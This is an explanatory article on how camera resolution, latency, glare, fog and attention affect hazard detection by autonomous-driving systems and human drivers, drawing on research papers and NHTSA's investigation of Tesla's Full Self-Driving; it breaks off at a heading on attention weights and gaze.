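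The clearest industrial result comes from NVIDIA's *Exploring Camera Encoder Designs for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Lakshmanan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which used 2 million scenes from eight cameras, with objects out to 250 m. Removing an early step that shrank the image doubled the input size in each direction. This raised average precision by 2 percentage points, mainly on distant objects, and quadrupled the computation. The full redesign raised the score from 72.8% to 79.2%, so most of the improvement came from changes to the network other than resolution.

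Later experiments on small objects found much larger gains. *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) compared inputs of 320 and 640 pixels for detecting people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The larger input raised the detection score from 0.303 to 0.459 and the share of road users found from 31% to 42%. *LRDDv3* (2026) compared inputs 640 and 1,920 pixels wide for detecting distant drones. The score rose from 0.543 to 0.822, and a stricter version that requires tighter boxes around each drone rose from 0.288 to 0.504.

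The number of pixels on each target can explain the difference from NVIDIA's 2 points. Extra resolution helps most when it makes many objects just large enough to detect. In an image 320 pixels wide, a pedestrian a short way down the road covers only a few pixels. NVIDIA's scenes contained plenty of cars and lorries that the network could already find at the lower resolution, so the average rose less. Drones are an extreme case because nearly all of the targets are tiny, so their result shouldn't be applied to a road scene as a whole.

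However, range can grow even more slowly than the square root of the pixel count. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) simulated sensors with pixels from 1.5 to 6 micrometres wide and trained a separate network for each. The distance at which average precision for cars fell to 0.5 varied by a factor of two, from 55 m to 110 m, although the number of pixels along a car's height varied by a factor of four.

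Many public tests also cover too short a distance to show how resolution affects detection at speed. *CAM3DNet* (2026) reports results on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset that scores vehicle detection only up to 50 m, less than half the distance a driver needs at 108 km/h. *TruckDrive* (2026) introduced a motorway dataset with 8-megapixel images and objects a kilometre away, which would be smaller than one pixel in older datasets. At that distance, detectors that draw boxes directly in the image can find objects, but those that place objects in three dimensions can't.

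### Why planning scores hardly change

Resolution matters much less in tests that score the path a car plans instead of the objects it detects. *SimWAM* (2026) plans a path from one front camera. The NAVSIM benchmark uses recorded drives to rate four seconds of planned driving for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. SimWAM scored 88.9 on it with images of 192 by 352 pixels, 90.3 with 384 by 672, and 90.6 with 768 by 1,344, although each step had about four times as many pixels as the one before.

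Many of those pixels may not be worth processing. *ConDenseDrive* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a network that ranked the patches of images from four cameras by how much they mattered for planning. At selected layers, the network kept the top 40% of each image's patches and merged the rest into one patch. The whole system ran twice as fast and planned slightly better, scoring 94.5 compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings.

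Recording detail and compressing it later seems to work better than never recording it. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared two ways of giving a planner the same amount of information. Building a detailed overhead map of the scene and then compressing it led to much better simulated driving than building a coarse map from the start.

Small hazards may still matter despite the flat scores, since few of the recorded scenes may have required the car to respond to one. The benefit of extra detail also seems to depend on how far ahead the car is planning. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that higher resolution improved planned paths mainly over longer horizons, while a lower resolution was competitive one second ahead.

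A planner needs enough pixels on a hazard to avoid it, but it may still make little use of them. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model in simulated scenes with and without a hazard 8 to 12 m ahead. A simple classifier could detect the hazard from the model's internal image features, but the model's planned path hit it every time. Removing the record of the car's own recent motion changed the planned speed far more than blanking the cameras did. A planner like that would score about the same at any resolution, so a flat curve can reflect a weakness in the planner.

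### What more pixels cost

Four times as many pixels usually means about four times the computation in the part of the network that processes images. If the chip stays the same size, each pixel also has a quarter of the area and collects less light. Finer angular resolution makes alignment more critical for pairs of cameras that measure distance, and *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* concludes that precise calibration becomes necessary.

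At 30 m/s, every 100 milliseconds of latency adds 3 m to a car's stopping distance. SimWAM took 509 milliseconds to plan at its lowest resolution, 518 at the middle one and 573 at the highest. Going from the lowest to the highest therefore added 64 milliseconds, or 1.9 m of stopping distance.

Most of the rest of the half-second went to planning, in which the model starts from a random path and refines it in ten steps. With five steps it took 297 milliseconds, which saves 6.6 m, and its score fell only from 90.3 to 90.1. With one step it took 115 milliseconds, but the score fell to 68.9. In *VITAL* (2026), another planner of this kind took 490 milliseconds with ten steps and 149 with one, a difference of 10 m. Cutting steps may therefore save far more distance than cutting pixels. These times are for powerful graphics cards and leave out the camera's exposure and the delay in the brakes.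 A planner that takes 518 milliseconds uses up the half-second that the 79 m calculation allows for everything.

Whether extra pixels are worth the delay depends on the hazard. Doubling the resolution from 32 to 64 pixels per degree would increase the distance at which the 15 cm object covers 10 pixels from 27 m to 55 m, far more than the 2 m lost to latency. At 32 pixels per degree, the adult pedestrian already covers 20 pixels at 156 m, well beyond the stopping distance, so the extra pixels would only add delay.

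Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, tested this trade-off in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their network drove using images from a single camera, either at full size or at three-quarters of the width and height, and they added artificial delays. At the same delay, the smaller images led to many more red-light violations but hardly affected lane keeping, because traffic lights are much smaller than lanes.

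They then tried a version that used small images by default and switched to full size within 5 m of a traffic light. Each row of the table covers 12 runs.

| Input size | Delay | Runs with a collision | Lane crossings per run | Red lights run, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 50 ms | 2 | 6.7 | 42 |
| Full | 100 ms | 1 | 9.8 | 14 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 0 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Three-quarters | 100 ms | 3 | 11.3 | 43 |
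| Full | 150 ms | 7 | 66.5 | 18 |
| Switching | 100 or 150 ms | 0 | 10.8 | 17 |

Switching gave nearly all of the benefit of full resolution at traffic lights without its drawbacks elsewhere. The difference between one collision and two in 12 runs could be chance, but the differences in red lights are large. The network got its distance to the lights from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to get it from a map, and the test covered only two simulated towns.

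With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 92% of its routes, but at 200 milliseconds it completed 8% or fewer. The drop began at around 150 milliseconds, a tenth of the reaction time used in the calculation for a human driver. This limit is specific to this controller. The network steered from one image at a time, so each command applied to a place the car had already left, and the errors built up. A delay before emergency braking only lengthens the stopping distance.

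### Drivers at night

A driver using low beams who first sees an unlit pedestrian 75 m away can stop in time from about 85 km/h at most, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s². Many people drive faster than that at night. At 108 km/h, the driver covers 45 m before braking and has 30 m left, so the car hits the pedestrian at 79 km/h.

A machine that could see no further than the driver but reacted in half a second would have 60 m left for braking, and would hit the pedestrian at 28 km/h. It could stop in time from about 105 km/h. A machine can therefore be safer than a typical driver at night without seeing any better. At 108 km/h it would still fail a standard that requires a car to be able to stop within the distance its sensors can see, but many people also drive too fast to stop within the distance they can see.

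Light, not resolution, limits both the camera and the driver here. At 75 m the adult covers 1.3°, which is already 42 pixels on the wide camera and about 120 samples at the centre of the driver's view. But headlight beams weaken on the way out and again on the way back. Jobert and colleagues point out that the light returning to the camera falls with the fourth power of distance. Headlights would have to be about 4.5 times as bright to get as much light back from a pedestrian at 109 m as from one at 75 m.

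## Testing vision in glare, darkness and fog

Forty pixels on a pedestrian are useful only if they differ from the surrounding pixels. That difference can disappear at night, in fog or under a low sun, even if the pixel count stays the same.

### How a sharp sensor loses a hazard

Each cell on a camera's chip collects electric charge as light falls on it, up to a limit. A full cell is saturated, meaning its reading stays at the maximum however much more light arrives. If sunlight scattered inside the lens saturates both the cells covering a pedestrian and the cells around them, they all give the same reading, and no software can separate the pedestrian from the background afterwards.

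Noise makes objects hard to detect in the dark. Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel that collects 100 on average will typically be off by about 10, the square root of 100. If asphalt sends an average of 100 photons to each pixel and a dark coat sends 95, the difference of 5 is only half the noise in a single pixel. Averaging over 400 pixels cuts the noise to about 0.5, and the coat stands out. Having more pixels cover an object therefore helps in the dark, provided that each one still collects as much light.

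Fog scatters light out of the path between the object and the lens, and scatters other light into it. The object's contrast falls with distance as

*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−3*d*/*V*)

where *C*₀ is the contrast close up, *d* is the distance, and *V* is the visibility, which meteorologists define as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 m, a pedestrian whose contrast is 0.5 close up has a contrast of 0.11 at 50 m and 0.025 at 100 m. Extra pixels don't change those numbers. Fog has the same effect on an eye and an ordinary camera, since both use visible light. By day, a good camera may still get more out of what remains. If each cell collects 10,000 photons, a 2.5% difference is 250 photons against noise of about 100. At night there are far fewer photons, and the headlamps light up the fog itself.

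Jobert and colleagues tested how water on the windscreen affects pedestrian detection by placing single drops of increasing size in front of a visible-light camera and a thermal camera. Without a drop, the detection network's confidence was above 95% for both. Drops wider than about 3 mm pushed the visible-light score below the team's 80% threshold, because a drop acts as an extra lens and puts the image out of focus. The thermal score didn't change. Water is opaque to heat radiation, so a drop blocks some of it instead of bending it, and even a 6 mm drop left 90% of the signal.

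The team measured drop sizes by hand and tested one drop at a time, and its members work for companies that make thermal sensors and windscreens. Still, the direction of the result can be trusted because the optics are simple. A driver sits well back from the glass and can look around a drop that would cover much of a small camera's view, so carmakers usually mount the front camera behind the area the wipers clean.

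### Dynamic range in decibels

Engineers usually state dynamic range in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene. Every factor of ten adds 20 dB, so a scene with a ratio of 1,000,000 to 1 has a dynamic range of 120 dB. An oncoming headlamp and a dark coat on an unlit verge can differ in brightness by that much.

In a single fixation, the eye can handle a brightness range of between roughly 1,000 to 1 and 10,000 to 1, depending on how researchers test it. Adaptation extends this to more than 10 billion to 1. The pupil can widen from about 2 mm to 8 mm, which lets in 16 times as much light, and the retina adjusts its sensitivity by much larger factors. But the cones take minutes to adapt fully to darkness, and the rods take about half an hour. A driver who goes from bright sun into a tunnel at 100 km/h travels 280 m in the first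 ten seconds, when their eyes have only begun to adapt.

A camera cell that holds 10,000 electrons, with electronic noise of 2 electrons, covers a brightness range of 5,000 to 1 in one exposure, similar to the eye's range in one fixation. Automotive sensors extend this range by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them. For example, a chip might take exposures of 16 milliseconds, 1 millisecond and a sixteenth of a millisecond. The longest collects 256 times as much light as the shortest, so the merged image covers about 1,280,000 to 1.

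| | Brightest to darkest | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Headlamp and dark coat | 1,000,000 to 1 | 120 |
| Eye, one fixation | about 1,000 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1 | 60 to 80 |
| Eye, with time to adapt | more than 10 billion to 1 | over 200 |
| Example camera, one exposure | 5,000 to 1 | 74 |
| Example camera, three exposures | 1,280,000 to 1 | 122 |

The merged image is noisier in places than one might expect from its 122 dB dynamic range. At the brightness where the long exposure saturates, software has to switch to the middle exposure, which has collected only 625 electrons instead of 10,000, so the signal drops from 100 times the noise to 25 times.

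Merging the exposures can leave a ghost image of a moving object because they cover different moments. A cyclist crossing at 10 m/s, 20 m ahead, moves 16 cm during the 16-millisecond exposure. That is about 15 pixels on a camera with 32 pixels per degree, so the cyclist is smeared in the long exposure but has a sharp outline in the short one.

Flicker is worse for traffic lights. Many LED lamps switch on and off too fast for people to notice. A lamp might flash 100 times a second and stay lit for 1 millisecond each time. An exposure of a sixteenth of a millisecond catches some of the flash in only about one frame in ten, so a red light looks unlit in the rest. The exposure would have to last 10 milliseconds to include a complete flash every time, and in daylight that saturates an ordinary cell. Some chips put a small, less sensitive cell beside each main one, which can stay exposed through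 a whole flash without filling up.

Data sheets also rate the chip without the lens. If a headlamp is a million times as bright as the coat, and the lens scatters one ten-thousandth of that brightness across a neighbouring area, the stray light there is 100 times as bright as the coat. A 120 dB chip behind that lens therefore produces an image with less than 120 dB of dynamic range. A useful test uses the complete camera, behind its windscreen, with the bright light in the scene.

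### Two questions for a tester

A test in bad conditions should answer two questions: what signal is left, and does the system detect that it is impaired?

A short detection range is manageable if the car slows down to suit it. A car that can detect a pedestrian only 50 m away in fog can drive safely at 50 km/h, but it will drive at 100 km/h if its software still assumes its clear-air range. Driver-assistance software also has to warn the driver in time. At 108 km/h, a driver who is already watching the road needs 109 m to stop, so the warning has to come at least 3.6 seconds before impact. A warning one second before impact leaves 30 m.

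A degradation detector can also be too sensitive. If it warned drivers every time the sun was low, they would learn to ignore it, so its designers have to balance needless alarms against missed bad scenes. A carmaker that reports only how many bad scenes its detector caught leaves out how many needless alarms it raised.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has written what amounts to a good test plan. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, officials asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures relative speed. They wanted each figure for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the severity stated. For the second question they asked for time intervals:

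- from an obscured area first coming into view to the system recognising it;
- from that recognition to the decision to keep driving or disengage;
- from first detection to an alert, and from the alert to disengagement.

They also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and for counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses.

### An experiment with emergency lights

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested what visual information remains when a police car's lights are flashing. They wanted to help explain 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles.

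Researchers fitted flashing lights to the roof of a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 with them on. They then ran four standard object detectors on every frame and recorded each detector's confidence score for the presence of a car. Confidence stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but it fluctuated with them on and fell below 0.4 for three of the detectors. One detector gave 0.98 for a frame with the lights off and 0.03 for another with them on.

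The design is worth copying because the car, camera and background stayed the same while only the lights changed. The team then varied the other parts one at a time. The swings appeared with seven driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone. They also appeared with different detectors, so a quirk of one network is unlikely to explain them.

To check the cause, they analysed the frequencies at which the confidence rose and fell, and found a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second. A light sensor pointed at the lamps in a laboratory measured the same frequency. At 108 km/h, a car travels 23 m during one cycle.

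The size of the effect depended on the lamps and the surroundings. In tests of 14 flash patterns, one detector found the car in 90% of frames with a blue set, even at a confidence threshold of 0.9. With a red and blue set, a fifth of its confidence scores were below 0.4. In videos taken from five metres away as daylight faded, the same detector's lowest confidence with the lights on was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in darkness, but its confidence stayed high in the dark when the lights were off.

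Real systems often add a tracker, software that links detections from frame to frame, but none of the three trackers the team applied to one recording made up for the lost detections. Existing flare-removal programs made the images look better but did not significantly improve detection, and they were too slow for driving. The team's combination of flare removal and retraining raised average confidence by 0.20 for two detectors and raised the lowest confidence values by 0.33, while running at 30 to 50 frames a second.

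Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detection software and warned that their findings may not explain the Tesla crashes. They tested four detectors trained on everyday photographs, whereas a carmaker's network would have been trained on far more images of roads at night. The researchers measured the detectors' confidence in identifying a parked car and did not test whether a moving car would brake. They also noted that earlier work had identified driver distraction as a main cause of the crashes. When they sent their results to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that deliberate changes to the environment fell outside its bug-reporting programme.

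### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla deals mainly with the second question, whether the car detects that its cameras are impaired. The agency had also asked about this after a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry trailer in 2016. Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from a bright sky. According to Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, NHTSA's questions included how the system determines that its sensor input is degraded and how it tells the driver.

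NHTSA opened the current case on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA investigation, covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA described the possible defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

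NHTSA closed that stage on 18 March 2026 and raised the case to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death, and had narrowed the alleged defect to the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. The closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system had not detected common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, the car lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

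Tesla built the detector when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes had it been on the cars at the time. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, because a driver may not brake even with an earlier warning.

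NHTSA also thinks Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with the system engaged. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter on Tesla's crash data that a car may send Tesla no data if a crash destroys its communication equipment. The nine crashes therefore can't show whether the crash rate is high or low. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a rate.

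The new stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In its opening summary, published under the same title, NHTSA said its concern also applied to Tesla's updated version of the detector, and it listed six more recent incidents to analyse. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla's main technical answer to glare is what it calls direct photon counting, which the company said on an April 2025 earnings call eliminates the degradation glare causes. In Tesla's public account, the network uses raw sensor readings and skips the processing that turns them into a picture for people. That could help a good deal where the processing discards information, for example by squeezing thousands of brightness levels into 256. It cannot restore a difference the sensor never recorded, so it would not help with saturated pixels or the view through a large raindrop.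 Tesla could show how much the change helps by publishing detection distances under glare with and without it.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla the 24-part request that contains the test questions above. The agency asked which cars and software versions use photon counting and requested Tesla's tests of it. It also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A carmaker might do that because drivers were getting too many needless alarms, but a quieter warning is easier to miss. NHTSA asked for any studies of how the change affected drivers.

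The letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. Officials suspect that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions exceeded the system's abilities or that they had to intervene.

Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA thinks bears on how well Tesla understood the limits of relying on cameras alone. In Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Fred Lambert argued that the document almost certainly shows radar catching things that cameras miss, but he hadn't read it and was guessing from the title.

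Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), these included the answers on photon counting, the radar document and the details of each crash. The answers on detection distances, time intervals and counts of missed and false alarms were still due in August. The engineering analysis was still open at that point, and NHTSA had neither found a defect nor sought a recall. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency does either or closes the case.

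Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked NHTSA to keep marked data on eight crash reports confidential, so outsiders may not see all of the evidence.

### Drivers in the same conditions

The person supervising a Tesla looks into the same sun as its cameras, so glare can impair both at once. Light scattered inside the eye spreads a veil over the scene, and vision scientists estimate its brightness with the Stiles–Holladay formula, 10*E*/*θ*². Here *E* is the light reaching the eye in lux and *θ* is the angle in degrees between the light source and the person's line of sight. Headlamps that deliver 1 lux from 3° away add a veil of about 1.1 candelas per square metre. A road under street lamps is about that bright, so the veil halves the contrast of everything on it. The usual age correction doubles the veil by about age 70.

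Headlights cause some glare. In August 2026, Tesla recalled 20,349 vehicles in the United States because their low beams may be too bright and reduce visibility for oncoming drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalling 20,000 US Vehicles Over Excessively Bright Low-Beam Headlights* (2026).

Darkness and bad weather are dangerous for human drivers. According to Jobert and colleagues, about 70% of pedestrian deaths in the United States and Europe happen at night, in poor weather or on poorly lit rural roads. They also write that current automatic braking, which combines a camera with radar, copes with most situations in good light but fails at night. From 2029, an American rule will require cars travelling at 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian in near darkness, below 0.2 lux.

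In fog, people also misjudge their own speed, though researchers disagree about whether they overestimate or underestimate it. In *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998) found that people judged foggy scenes to be moving more slowly than clear ones, and drove faster as the fog thickened when trying to hold a set speed in a simulator. In *Foggy perception slows us down*, Pretto and colleagues (2012) objected that those scenes reduced contrast equally at all distances, whereas real fog hides distant things more than near ones. When they simulated fog that thickened with distance, people overestimated their speed and slowed down. The second simulation is closer to real fog, so the popular belief that fog makes drivers speed up without realizing it is poorly supported.

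Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Speed choice and driving performance in simulated foggy conditions*, found that drivers could keep to their lane until the fog was very dense, but did not slow down enough to stop for an obstacle. Drivers need to see only the nearest stretch of road to steer, which may be why they felt able to carry on.

The stopping formula gives a rough safe speed for a given visibility. With 50 m of visibility, a wet road that allows braking at 3.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a driver can go no faster than 51 km/h and still stop in time. At 80 km/h, the driver would hit a stationary car at about 70 km/h. A machine with the same view and a reaction time of half a second could drive at up to 61 km/h, but at 80 km/h it would still hit the car at about 54 km/h.

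## Checking where drivers and machines look

Even in clear daylight, a driver who is looking elsewhere can hit a pedestrian in plain view. A car's cameras can cover every direction at once, but the network that processes their images can still plan a path as if the pedestrian weren't there. Testers therefore have to find out which parts of a scene affect the driving, which is harder than finding out what the eye or camera recorded.

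### Gaze follows the task

In *Where We Look When We Steer*, Land and Lee (1994) recorded drivers' gaze and steering together on a winding road. The drivers relied mainly on the tangent point, the spot on the inside of a bend where the edge of the road seems to reverse direction. They looked for it one to two seconds before each bend and kept looking back at it as they went round.

A driver can judge how sharp a bend is from the direction of this point. Suppose the driver is *d* metres from the inside edge of the road and the tangent point lies at an angle *θ* from the car's heading. The curvature of the bend, which is one divided by its radius *r*, is then

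1/*r* ≈ *θ*²/(2*d*)

with *θ* in radians. If the edge is 2 m away and the tangent point is 10° to the side, the radius is about 130 m. One well-aimed look gives the driver enough to start turning the wheel. Later researchers have argued that drivers look at the stretch of road they are about to drive over, which lies only a few degrees from the tangent point. Either way, drivers look at the place that matters for the next steering decision.

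Drivers get better at aiming their gaze with practice. According to Vater and colleagues, experienced drivers look mostly at the road ahead and further along it, while novices look around much more widely. Experts may be better at using peripheral vision, or at keeping their attention on the most important part of the scene. Gaze recordings alone can't separate these explanations. Because experts rarely look at roadside hazards, a researcher who counted only fixations could even conclude that they know less about them.

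### What drivers see without looking

Drivers centre the car using road markings they aren't looking at, and they steer worse when the markings are visible on only one side. When the car drifts slightly, the markings move in the driver's view, and peripheral vision detects that movement well. In one simulator experiment in the review, drivers could tell from the periphery that a road sign had changed, but had to look straight at it to tell whether it was now a stop sign or a give-way sign.

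Drivers can also react to a hazard before looking at it. One study in the review found that people detected hazards in traffic scenes 200 to 400 milliseconds before their eyes landed on them. A test that measures reaction time from the first fixation therefore makes drivers seem faster than they are. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3 to 6 m in those 200 to 400 milliseconds.

For *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards* (2020), Benjamin Wolfe, Ruth Rosenholtz and colleagues showed people very short clips of real road scenes, some with a collision about to happen, and varied the length of the clips to find how long a glance people needed. People in their early twenties needed about 220 milliseconds of video to detect a hazard and about 390 to choose which way to steer around it. People aged 55 to 69 needed about 400 milliseconds to detect a hazard and about 600 to choose which way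 to steer.

The eye takes about 200 milliseconds to start a jump, so the younger group had almost no time to look directly at the hazard. They must have detected many hazards from the scene as a whole. These times are the best case because people in a laboratory know that a hazard may appear in the next clip, unlike someone an hour into a familiar commute. The times also don't include moving a foot to the brake.

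Experience also guides attention towards places where hazards tend to appear. In *Context-dependent modulation of spatial attention* (Britt, Chau and Sun, 2025), licensed drivers followed a red car in a simulator and were told to keep their eyes on it. A marker flashed at the roadside, and about a second later a pedestrian appeared for half a second, 9° from the line of sight. The drivers reported whether the pedestrian's arm was up or down. The marker sped up responses more when the pedestrian faced the road than when the pedestrian faced away, although this direction was irrelevant to the task.

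The control conditions make this result convincing. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the road scene, kept the simulated car still, or replaced the pedestrian with a lamp post. The drivers gave priority to a person who might step out, but only while they were driving. Each of the three experiments had 24 to 29 participants, nearly all students of about 19, so the habit seems to form early.

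### The trouble with a fixed "useful field"

Researchers often describe a driver's vision by a useful field of view, the area from which a person can take in information without moving the eyes or head. Popular diagrams draw it as a circle reaching about 15° from the point of gaze, with nothing visible outside. Vater and colleagues call this a misconception, since drivers use information from well outside such a circle to steer and detect hazards.

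The usual limits come from experiments with isolated objects on a single screen and a fixed point of gaze. Bickerdt, Wendland and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the tracked line of sight*, objected that a road has many things changing at once across a wide view. The limits also depend on the kind of change. People can notice movement across almost the whole visual field, but can identify colours only within about 30° of the line of sight. The team wanted to replace the single boundary with a probability of noticing each kind of change, so they seated 50 people in a car surrounded by screens covering 147°. The participants could move their eyes freely while some of 150 small shapes changed colour, changed form or wiggled.

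Britt and colleagues point out that scores on useful-field tests correlate with drivers' accident risk, so a low score may still be a good reason to examine a driver further. But the edge of the useful field isn't the limit of what a driver can see. Mental load and stress make peripheral information harder to use, but Vater and colleagues doubt that they cause true tunnel vision, in which the driver can't perceive anything beyond a certain angle.

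### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister estimated that a person's senses take in about a billion bits per second, while their behaviour amounts to about ten bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits are enough to pick one option out of about a thousand.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the lower figure includes only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. For a typist, it includes which key comes next but not how hard the finger lands. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and a character of ordinary English carries only about one bit because the preceding letters make it easy to guess.

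If the figures are right, people use about one part in a hundred million of the information that reaches their senses to make choices. The bottleneck in human driving would then be selecting what to attend to, and looking at the right thing would help more than sharper eyesight.

There are good objections to this comparison. Xie and Alanwar (2026) write in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the estimates are accurate only to about a factor of ten. They also cite a much lower figure for the output of the retina, about ten million bits per second, which would make the ratio one in a million. Speech alone carries about 39 bits per second, so "about ten" is also a loose description of behaviour.

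Sauerbrei and Pruszynski raised an objection that matters more for driving. They argued that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information a person handles. An experienced driver holds a lane largely unconsciously but decides deliberately whether to overtake. The ten-bit limit could therefore apply to overtaking decisions and hardly at all to lane keeping.

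The two figures also measure different things, and a machine would have a similar gap. One 8.3-megapixel camera running at 30 frames a second with 12 bits per pixel delivers about 3 billion bits per second. The car's steering and pedal commands would amount to very few bits per second if we counted only the differences that changed the outcome. The gap supports the claim that a driver can make only a few deliberate decisions per second, but not the broader claim that people perceive very little of the scene.

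### Looking without seeing

Accident researchers use the term "looked but failed to see" for crashes in which a driver looked towards another road user and drove into their path anyway. A typical case is a driver who checks a junction and pulls out in front of a bicycle. The driver may have been looking for cars, or the cyclist may have been hard to pick out from other shapes in the driver's peripheral vision. Nobody knows how often drivers miss people they have looked at, partly because what a driver noticed is hard to measure.

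Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, tried to measure what drivers perceive on real roads. Thirteen men made 91 left turns at busy junctions in Delft, in a car that tracked their eyes and detected other road users with its own cameras. After each turn, the driver parked and picked out the road users he had just encountered from a set of photographs that included others he had not. One of the researchers had labelled each road user as relevant or irrelevant to the turn, mostly according to who had to give way.

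The drivers looked within 2° of 72.8% of the relevant road users but later recognised only 36.1%. For irrelevant ones, the figures were 27.8% and 19.4%. Gaze could predict whether a road user was relevant, but not whether the driver would recognise them. The drivers recognised 18% of the road users they had never looked within 10° of, though some of these may have been lucky guesses.

These results don't mean that drivers failed to see two thirds of the people who mattered, since the test came about a minute after the turn and used small cropped photographs. A driver could easily notice a cyclist, give way and then forget what the cyclist looked like. But the study shows that whether a driver fixated on someone is weak evidence of whether the driver was aware of them.

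Distraction is easiest to detect when it takes the driver's eyes off the road. At 108 km/h, a car travels 60 m during a two-second look at a phone. But a driver doing mental arithmetic aloud tends to look at the road ahead more than usual and still reacts more slowly to changes. In one experiment reviewed by Vater and colleagues, extra mental load improved lane keeping. A camera that checks only whether the driver's eyes are on the road would miss this distraction, as would a test that measured only steering. Some drivers compensate by slowing down or leaving a bigger gap to the car ahead.

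Drivers also have blind spots. Each eye has one where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but the other eye covers it. The car's bodywork is a bigger problem. A windscreen pillar 10 cm wide and 70 cm from the driver hides a strip about 4 m wide from one eye at a distance of 30 m. Because the two eyes look past the pillar from slightly different positions, the strip hidden from both is only about 1.6 m wide, but that is still enough to hide a cyclist approaching nearly head-on. When two vehicles are on a straight collision course at steady speeds, each stays at the same angle as seen from the other, so a cyclist who starts behind the pillar can remain there until the crash. Drivers can see around the pillar by moving their heads, but they have to remember to do it. Cameras mounted around the outside of a car can avoid this blind spot, although they can have gaps close to the bodywork.

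### How a network attends to a scene

A car's network can process images taken by all its cameras at the same moment. Stapel and colleagues note that machine detection also doesn't lose vigilance over time. But it works reliably only in conditions similar to those in its training examples.

Many recent networks are transformers, a design built around a calculation called attention. A simplified version for a driving network goes as follows.

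1. The network cuts each camera image into patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a list of numbers that describes it.
2. From each list it calculates three more, called the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys determine how strongly patches are linked, and values hold the content that passes between them.
3. It multiplies the query of one patch by the key of every patch, which gives one score per pair, and divides each score by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the lists.
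4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. The network adds up the values in proportion to those weights, and the sum becomes the patch's new description.

In mathematical notation, the last three steps are softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the queries, keys and values. If a patch has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three patches, its weights for them are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The patches can come from different cameras, so a patch showing the front of a lorry in one image can use information from a patch showing its back in the next. The network repeats the calculation in many layers, with several sets of weights in each.

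The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of patches. Six images of 704 by 256 pixels contain 4,224 patches, which form about 18 million pairs of patches. Six images of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels contain 54,000 patches, which form almost 3 billion pairs. Many networks therefore process only some of the pairs.

### Why attention weights aren't gaze

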